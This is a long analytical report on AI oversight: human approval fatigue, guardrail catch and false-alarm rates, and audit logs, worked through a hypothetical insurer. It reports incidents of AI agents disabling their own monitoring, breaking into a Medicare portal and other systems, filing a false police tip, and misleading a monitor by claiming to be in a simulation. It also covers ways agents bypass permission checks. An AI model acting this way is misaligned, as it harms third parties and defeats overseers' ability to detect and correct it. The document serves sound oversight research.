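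*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher catch rate among people who don't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the tasks and 7 that overreached, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent about 8 seconds on each decision.

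Several differences could explain the gap between 14% and 60%. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had little chance to get bored. Yan's session was also short. The experiments differed in all of these ways, so they do not show which difference matters most.

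Yan's definition of an error is also debatable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Only 7 let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. If the airport call doesn't count as an error, the catch rate is higher than 60%.

Another group of 35 participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the assistant asked about an overreach action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan's study does not show why they were more lenient. Participants reported a high sense of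 control under every design, so that feeling did not indicate how well they were protected.

### Why concern about risk is not enough

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little support for the idea that training developers about the dangers would fix careless approval. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving coding agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

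Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving the agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. An agent can delete a database or read a password file without leaving any sign of it in the finished code, so an organisation's requirement for careful code review does not cover what the agent does while writing it.

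The survey can't provide a catch rate because the developers were volunteers describing their own habits, and because an action approved without close review isn't necessarily harmful. It does suggest that warnings alone are a weak remedy, since more than 60% of the developers were already very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and excessive permissions.

### Amazon's case against human approval

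In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told the technology news site *The Register* that human approval of AI agents' actions works badly at high speed. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* and Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* also report his argument. Brandwine compared approvers to hospital staff who run to the first alarms but stop reacting after enough false ones. He said approvers also start carefully and get worse, and nobody notices until something serious happens. Amazon therefore prefers automated rules about what each agent may do.

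Brandwine's other objection is that an agent that is refused without explanation may try to reach the same goal by another route. Clubic reports that Amazon got better results when it told the agent why an action was forbidden, for example because it would affect a live system. Any reviewer who catches one bad action may therefore only delay the harm if the agent can find another way to cause it.

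Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* notes that the company sells AI agents for software development and security, as well as an AI recruiter that interviews applicants with no human in the loop. These products are worth more to customers if they don't have to pay someone to approve each step. But Salerno and colleagues had no such product to sell, and their respondents described the same fading attention in themselves.

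After a series of outages, Amazon decided internally to require a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon disputed how much AI was to blame. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company attributed one incident to an engineer who acted on inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This may be a case of automation bias, although it's unclear from Amazon's account whether the engineer had reason to doubt the advice.

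The two positions are compatible. Brandwine objects to people approving actions several times a minute, whereas a senior engineer reviewing a code change has more expertise and usually more time. Anthropic makes a similar exception for high-stakes changes to live systems, where it still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. None of this shows how many errors Amazon's senior engineers catch, and they too may tire if the number of changes keeps growing.

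### When review does better

Reviewers do better when they have something specific to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on reviewers who checked whether court filings for a debt met a list of requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. In a paired comparison (n = 204), reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the passages it relied on were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without it, which implies a rise from about 88% to about 94%. They also spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and errors about the outstanding balance fell by 62%.

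The reviewers were checking legal filings with the AI system's help. The gain is therefore good evidence about how to equip a reviewer, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch the system's own mistakes. Citations can help with those mistakes too, because a reviewer can open the cited passage and see whether it supports the answer, while a confidence score provides no source to check.

Wu and colleagues' survey of developers shows a similar pattern. Those who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) less often approved four types of risky action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely. Still, inspecting diffs was one of the few habits associated with more careful approval, while general care in reviewing code was not.

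Dividing the work may also help. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2026, people and AI systems performed better together when they handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from the AI when it explained its answers. These comparisons are across experiments, so something else about the tasks could explain the results. But the results fit the idea that a person contributes more by doing the part they are good at than by checking everything.

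According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers see, as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Sending them fewer, riskier cases gives them more time for each and makes errors more common among the cases they see. But any errors in the remaining cases go out unreviewed, so the organisation has to select cases well. The study did not test how well reviewers performed on the cases they received.

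Asking some reviewers for less may be more realistic. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three tasks, which they regard as increasingly demanding: taking over when an AI system reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and reaching a joint result better than either could achieve alone. A handler who takes over whenever the system cannot read an invoice needs a working alert and enough skill to process the claim. Finding errors the system makes with high confidence is much harder, and most promises of "human review" imply that the handler can do it.

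There is still little evidence from ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the research as mostly conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Reviewers in a real office can consult colleagues and may face consequences for missing errors, but they also have deadlines and a constant backlog. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work.

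### The insurer's claims handler

Suppose the insurer's guardrail stops 100 of the month's 200 wrong drafts and no correct ones. The handler then reads 9,900 drafts, 100 of them wrong. The handler would catch about 14 of the wrong drafts at the rate of Anthropic's testers, and about 60 at the rate of Yan's participants. A claims handler differs from both a paid tester and a member of the public supervising a travel assistant, so the insurer should not use either number as an estimate. But it has no good reason to assume that the handler catches nearly all the wrong drafts, which it implies by treating review as the final safeguard.

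False alarms could matter just as much. Yan's participants refused about 6% of the necessary actions. At that rate, the handler would reject nearly 590 of the 9,800 correct drafts a month, far more than the number of wrong drafts. Some of the affected customers would only wait longer for a correct decision, but others might get a wrong one because the handler changed a correct draft.

The insurer can help handlers catch errors before it has measured their catch rate. It should put the policy clause and the relevant evidence next to each conclusion, so that handlers can check the reasoning without searching. It should also not penalize handlers for rejecting a draft with good reason. If handlers cannot spend several minutes on each draft, the insurer could have them review only refusals and large payments, and perhaps have them decide the most difficult claims before they see the AI system's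 answer.

Sending the handler only the drafts with low confidence scores would save the most time, but it would be riskier because the system may give high scores to drafts that apply the exclusion dropped in February. Those letters would go to customers without review. The handler's approval rate would also fall because the remaining drafts were worse, and a manager who watched only that rate could easily conclude that review had become more careful.

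## Do guardrails stop what they are meant to stop?

Unlike a claims handler, who tires, the automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. In tests by their developers, the best guardrails now stop most harmful requests and actions and rarely interrupt legitimate work. They do much worse on ambiguous cases, they can't stop actions that never reach them, and a routine update to the underlying model can multiply their false alarms.

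### How the main kinds work

An input filter checks a request before the AI system answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before anyone sees it. The simplest filters look for patterns, such as a string of 16 digits. Others use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to break a rule, and block any text that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. A probe is a small classifier that needs little extra computation because it reads values a language model has already computed while processing a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks.

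Limits on tools and permissions restrict what the AI system can do. The insurer could let its system read claims but not pay them, or have the payment software reject any payment over $1,000 that a person hasn't approved.

In the third kind of guardrail, a second model judges what the first one proposes to do. Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check in Anthropic's experiment, combines this with the other two kinds. A fixed list allows harmless actions such as reading files. Edits inside the user's project folder also go through unchecked, because the user can review them later. Almost everything else goes to a judging model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews it again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the judging model so that they can't influence it to approve an action.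 A separate filter scans the web pages and files that the agent reads for planted instructions.

The IBM developers worried that checks like this are as unpredictable as the agents they check, and a judging model may also miss the same cases as the model it judges.

### Fixed rules and statistical checks

A fixed rule, such as the $1,000 limit, blocks the listed action every time if the software works, but it doesn't block actions that nobody listed. Classifiers and judging models are statistical checks. They can detect a problem that nobody described in advance, but they sometimes miss one or flag something harmless.

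AI agents can break written rules, although software teams often treat a file of such rules as a control. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page rules file for coding agents with a gate, a simple filter with no AI model in it, placed in front of a mock online service. Behind the gate, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked them all. With no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

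These numbers are too small to show whether the rules changed what the agents tried to do. Because of a script error, Dhuri also never tested the rules file without the gate at three of the study's four boundaries. The result for the gate is more convincing, because anyone can read a short list of blocked requests and check that the filter enforces it. One agent, Codex CLI, followed a rule in the file that conflicted with its tasks, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

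Some rules that sound fixed depend on a statistical check. To enforce "never spend money", for example, a system has to decide which actions spend money. Yan built a program in which a language model sorted an agent's tools by their names and descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it sent uncertain cases to the user, 11% still got through without review and unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the error rates would probably be lower on an ordinary set. The insurer's payment limit avoids this problem because the software only has to compare two numbers.

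### The case for enforcement built into the system

In *The Two Boundaries*, Alan McCann of the company Mashin argues that organisations should build enforcement into a system from the start. McCann starts from a mismatch between what a system can do and what its guardrails cover. Suppose an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its emails for confidential data. The agent could still leak the data by putting it into a web address and visiting the page. A second filter could block that route but leave others open.

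McCann's remedy is to give the AI system no direct way to act. The system can only submit a structured request, such as one to send a particular email to a particular address. A single gate checks the permissions and either carries out the request or rejects it. Every action therefore passes through the gate, including actions that nobody anticipated. Complete coverage matters more for agents that take many steps. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes to an action, and each action is independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes it.

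*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found a gap of this kind. Of 253 actions that changed something on a computer system, 36.8% never reached the judging model, so a better model would not have stopped them. Many were edits to project files, which auto mode lets through. When the usual command for a cleanup task was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

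McCann also relies on Rice's theorem, which proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as complying with a policy. The theorem is correct but has limited relevance here, because a guardrail can judge one output or action at a time instead of predicting everything a program might do. McCann accepts this but replies that nobody can formally define "harmful" for ordinary language, so filters will always make some errors. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish how often they make them, and an insurer would care a great deal whether its filter missed half of the wrong letters or one in a thousand.

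The bigger difficulty is that the gate can only enforce the policy it is given, and McCann acknowledges that it will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. A gate could guarantee that no payment above $1,000 leaves the insurer without approval. But the system is allowed to send refusal letters, so the gate would not stop one that refuses a valid claim. To catch that error, the insurer needs a statistical check or a person. Built-in enforcement would ensure that every letter reaches the check, but it would not help the check find the 200 wrong drafts.

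The argument is therefore strongest for harmful actions that an organisation can list in advance, such as deleting records or making large payments. McCann's version also requires companies to redesign most existing agent systems, although an insurer can get part of the benefit by enforcing limits in its payment software. Whatever the design, the agent should not be able to change its own controls. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during coding tasks, according to an ABC News report published by The Pulse of NH (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

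### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose the insurer buys a statistical filter with a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The filter produces these results in a month:

| | Wrong drafts | Correct drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 490 | 590 |
| Passed | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 100 of the 590 flags, or 17%, mark real errors. Most are false alarms, despite the low false alarm rate, because there are 49 correct drafts for every wrong one. If *p* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that mark real errors is *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Catching every wrong draft with the same false alarm rate would raise that share only to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 51%, even if the filter still missed half the errors.

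Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the insurer does with the flags. If it blocks every flagged draft automatically, it stops nearly five correct decisions for each wrong one. If a handler reads the flagged drafts, the filter is much more useful, because about one in six of them is wrong, compared with one in 50 of all drafts. At ten minutes a draft, the handler would spend about an hour for each error among the flagged drafts, compared with more than eight hours among drafts chosen at random. The handler still has to recognise the errors, and the 100 wrong drafts that passed the filter still need another control.

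The same arithmetic makes published results hard to transfer from one organisation to another. *StepShield* (2026) tested checks on AI agents, using a set of cases in which 8.1% involved an agent that had gone rogue. A judging model caught 95.4% of these with a false alarm rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts were real. With the same two rates, only 26% of the insurer's alerts would be real, because only 2% of its drafts are wrong. A check that used fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only 9% of its alerts were real.

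### False alarms in real use

The insurer's 5% is a realistic false alarm rate for some filters. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its filter blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text requests from real traffic, and at most 0.6% of harmless requests that mixed text with other media. The rates were higher on test sets of harmless requests, at about 6% for one version and 14% to 15% for others. Tests on unusually tricky material can therefore make a filter look worse than it is in daily use. But *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guardrail models, found that LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked large amounts of safe content.

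Anthropic has published much lower rates for the classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI processors, the first version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

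*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer version that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. A lightweight probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, so checking most conversations takes very little computation. Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it. None found a single method that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those from an unprotected model. Long trials with people who keep changing their approach are better evidence than fixed test sets, which overstate how well a guardrail protects against people who adapt to it.

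These are some of the clearest cases of a guardrail that helps, but the low flag rate is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about anything near the forbidden subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the first version's false alarm rates as 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder, expert-level set. A working chemist could therefore have been wrongly flagged far more often than the average suggests. A flag rate also doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through.

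### From the test set to real use

Catch rates can fall sharply when cases are less clear. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside a company, but 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judging model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, when one user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the judging model treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

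Ji and colleagues concentrated on cases like this. Their 128 tasks made the user's goal clear but left its scope or risk vague, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Among the actions that reached the judging model, it missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Anthropic had measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents. The two sets of results are compatible because most everyday actions are easy to judge, and Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones. A company whose staff give vague instructions about important systems should expect results between the two, and it can't tell where without testing its own cases.

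Anthropic has since strengthened the check using some of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran against it. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also did better on attacks that Anthropic had not seen, catching about half of those the old one had missed and missing about 2% of those the old one had caught. But the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

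Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, and calls this evidence that the check is effective. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 legitimate actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests worked poorly on long ones, which are common in real use. New designs helped, but the probes also needed varied training data. They got better results by using a probe for clear cases and a full language model for uncertain ones. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and it used that model for less than 10% of requests.

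### When the underlying model changes

A guardrail can also get worse after an organisation has tested it properly. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless requests, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probes or their thresholds. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1% to 15%.

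The usual benchmark score would not have revealed the problem, because it barely moved in any of the comparisons. It measures whether harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones. If an update raises every request's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless requests cross the threshold. In the worst case, the insurer's filter would flag nearly 1,500 correct drafts a month instead of about 100. Staff would notice that quickly, but they would be less likely to notice a filter that had become too permissive, because it would interrupt them less often.

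Shire and Kim assumed that companies leave thresholds unchanged after an update and did not study how often this happens. They tested a remedy that takes little work: the operator runs a saved set of harmless requests through the new model and resets the threshold so that the probe again flags 1% of them. This restored the intended false alarm rate in all nine comparisons for which they report that rate. To measure the catch rate, the operator also needs known harmful examples.

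### How much of the safety comes from the guardrail

An AI model may refuse a harmful request by itself, but results tables often show that refusal as the guardrail's. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the guardrail's blocks and the model's own refusals separately. With the same guardrail and the same models, the guardrail's share of the refusals was 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99% across three settings that would look identical in an ordinary results table. A buyer who sees only the total can't tell whether the guardrail added anything.

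Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions planted in web pages and other material could make coding agents do harm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded without this guardrail, so it had almost nothing to stop. The same test provides better evidence for OpenAI's automatic review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds, from 19.0% with full access to 5.8%. Anthropic presented the comparison as favourable to its own products, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the review.

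Permissions can have a similarly large effect. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted an unsafe action in 82% of cases, but external checks stopped half of those attempts, so unsafe actions took effect in 41% of cases. An organisation that recorded only completed harm would not see how often the model attempted unsafe actions, or how much it was relying on the checks to stop them.

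More elaborate guardrails do not always add more protection. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which a model predicts the consequences of an action before an agent takes it. When the prediction could block the action, safety scores on digital office tasks rose for all four models tested, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell for three of them, and the agents processed about six times as much text. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three.

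When the agents received the prediction only as advice, they usually changed their planned action on the office tasks, but this improved safety in at most a fifth of the cases. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so accurate predictions can't explain all of the gains. Being made to reconsider may have helped, in which case a prompt to stop and check could provide part of the benefit with much less compute.

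## Do audit logs and mandatory audits lead to correction?

When a reviewer and a guardrail both miss a wrong decision, the audit log may hold the only record of it. The log can lead to a correction only if the system records the event, someone looks at the record and recognises the problem, someone with authority acts on it, and the organisation repairs the harm. If any step fails, the customer is no better off than without a log.

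In two incidents in 2026, AI companies had records of what their systems did but took weeks or months to notice it. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to have their tools audited and to publish the results, but it doesn't require them to act on the results.

### An insurer with only a log

Suppose the insurer switches off its guardrail, reassigns its reviewer and keeps only the log. All 10,000 decisions go out each month, including the 200 wrong ones. At the end of the month a manager reads a random 1% of them. This sample of 100 contains 2 wrong decisions on average and has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of containing none.

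The manager also has to recognise the errors. They would find at least one error in about 70% of months with the 60% catch rate of Yan's participants, and in about 24% of months with the 14% rate of Anthropic's paid testers. Even a manager who recognised every error they reviewed would find only about 2 of the 200 errors, and those customers would already have received the wrong letter.

The log is much more useful when errors share a cause. Suppose that 60 of the 200 wrong decisions apply the exclusion that the insurer dropped in February. There is a 45% chance that the manager's sample includes at least one of them in a single month, and an 84% chance over three months. Once the manager recognises one, staff can search the log for every refusal that cites the exclusion and reopen all 180 claims. A small random sample is therefore a reasonable way to find a common fault if the insurer can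 wait, though it is a poor way to find individual errors. The manager would have to read about 500 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing one of these refusals in the first month.

If the log stores each letter but not the policy wording that applied, the manager can't see this error any more than the handler could. The manager may also lack the authority to reopen claims, so another department has to act on the finding. Of the measures used by the review boards that Hadley and colleagues interviewed, the count of overdue findings comes closest to measuring repair, because it shows whether anyone dealt with a problem after the board found it.

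### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

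The recording step worked in two places. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic could later quote the tip and that the police found it in the website's records once they knew to look. But the log played no part in keeping the false lead out of a murder case. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police did not explain why it went to spam, so it's unclear whether a well-designed filter or luck stopped it.

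Noticing the tip took much longer. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, though by its own dates the delay was 81 days.

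Correction was fairly quick after that. Anthropic told the police that it had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. Anthropic judges in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for a tip that no detective read, but the impact would have been just as small if Anthropic had kept no record. Any benefit from the record would come from the changes preventing future false tips.

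### The breach of a Medicare portal

The Australian case is better documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending early on 19 June, Australian time. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

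OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| AI system acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| Company notices | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, up to 54 days later |
| Company tells the agency | 7 October, 9 days after noticing | 10 September, at least 29 days after noticing |
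| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days |

OpenAI said it did not report the breach as soon as it found it because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, because OpenAI had to establish what the agent had reached. It could then tell Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. But OpenAI did not need to finish investigating before giving an early warning that something had happened.

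Reporting was also slow. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff spent the next working days checking the claim, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. The agency was responsible for part of this delay. An organisation that receives reports of harm needs its own version of the chain, starting with someone to monitor incoming reports.

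The delay mattered even though OpenAI found no sign that its agent had taken personal information. Services Australia confirmed the portal's security flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it. Other attackers could presumably have found the same flaw during that time. OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 days before telling the only organisation that could fix it. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia's own monitoring had noticed the intrusion.

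In both cases, the recording step worked, and noticing the problem took the most time. Reporting accounted for a small part of the delay in Philadelphia and a large part in Australia. These two cases can't show how long noticing usually takes, because the public hears only of incidents that somebody eventually found.

### Searching the records

Closer review of logs does find more problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what its models wrote and did, from cybersecurity tests in which it thought the models might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, stopping all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, but the earliest incident dated from April.

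The search had also missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, whose record had been in storage since January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

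Random sampling would very likely have missed the four incidents, which involved seven test runs. If each run left one transcript, a 1% sample of the 481 million would contain 4.8 million transcripts and still have a 93% chance of missing all seven. The insurer's errors were far more common, at 200 in 10,000. To find rare and serious events, an organisation has to search for particular signs of trouble, and it will miss events whose signs nobody thought to search for.

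Finding the right record may not be enough, because a reader can misjudge it. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor. A log that includes an AI system's explanation of its actions can therefore make a harmful action look acceptable. The insurer's manager would face a similar problem if the log stored a persuasive justification beside each refusal.

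People can also see a warning and misjudge how serious it is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to AI agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. An internal team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

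The decision may have seemed more reasonable that night than it does in hindsight. Most alerts can be false alarms even when a monitor is fairly accurate, and staff who stopped a test at every alert might get little testing done. The report does not give the number of alerts those staff had already seen that month.

Anthropic has since tried to reduce the steps between detecting a problem and correcting it. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so stopping the action no longer depends on someone reading a log in time. Like other guardrails, it misses some cases and raises false alarms.

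### New York City's audit law

A government can also require audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion, typically by scoring or ranking candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones up to $1,500.

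The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its audit duty, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

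Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether their tool is covered. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide that it needs no audit because a recruiter weighs the score along with everything else. If that recruiter mostly follows the score, the tool goes unaudited and gets little human review.

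Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, can ask employers directly. But the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Department staff had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

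Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them and can't see how it ranked anyone else. The insurer's customers have the same difficulty recognizing a wrong refusal. Two complaints are therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. The Comptroller found 17 potential violations, which is good evidence that the department was missing problems a closer look would find.

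### Did the audits reduce bias?

Neither evaluation shows whether audits lead employers to correct bias in hiring. They show that few employers published audits and that the city enforced the law weakly, which would limit any benefit. The law could still reduce bias at the employers that comply, but even full compliance might not change hiring.

The published audits don't show whether auditing leads to correction either. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really have had that little bias. Employers with worse results may also have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law didn't cover it and published nothing. Dropping the tool would reduce bias, while publishing nothing would only hide it, but the published audits would look the same in both cases. The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that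 use the same tool, so a good average may hide poor results at one of them. To find out whether the audits help, researchers would need selection rates from before and after the first audit, preferably with similar employers outside the city for comparison.

Better evidence that an audit can lead to correction comes from a case with no legal duty. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. All three products did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates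 of 31% and 22.5% for that group.

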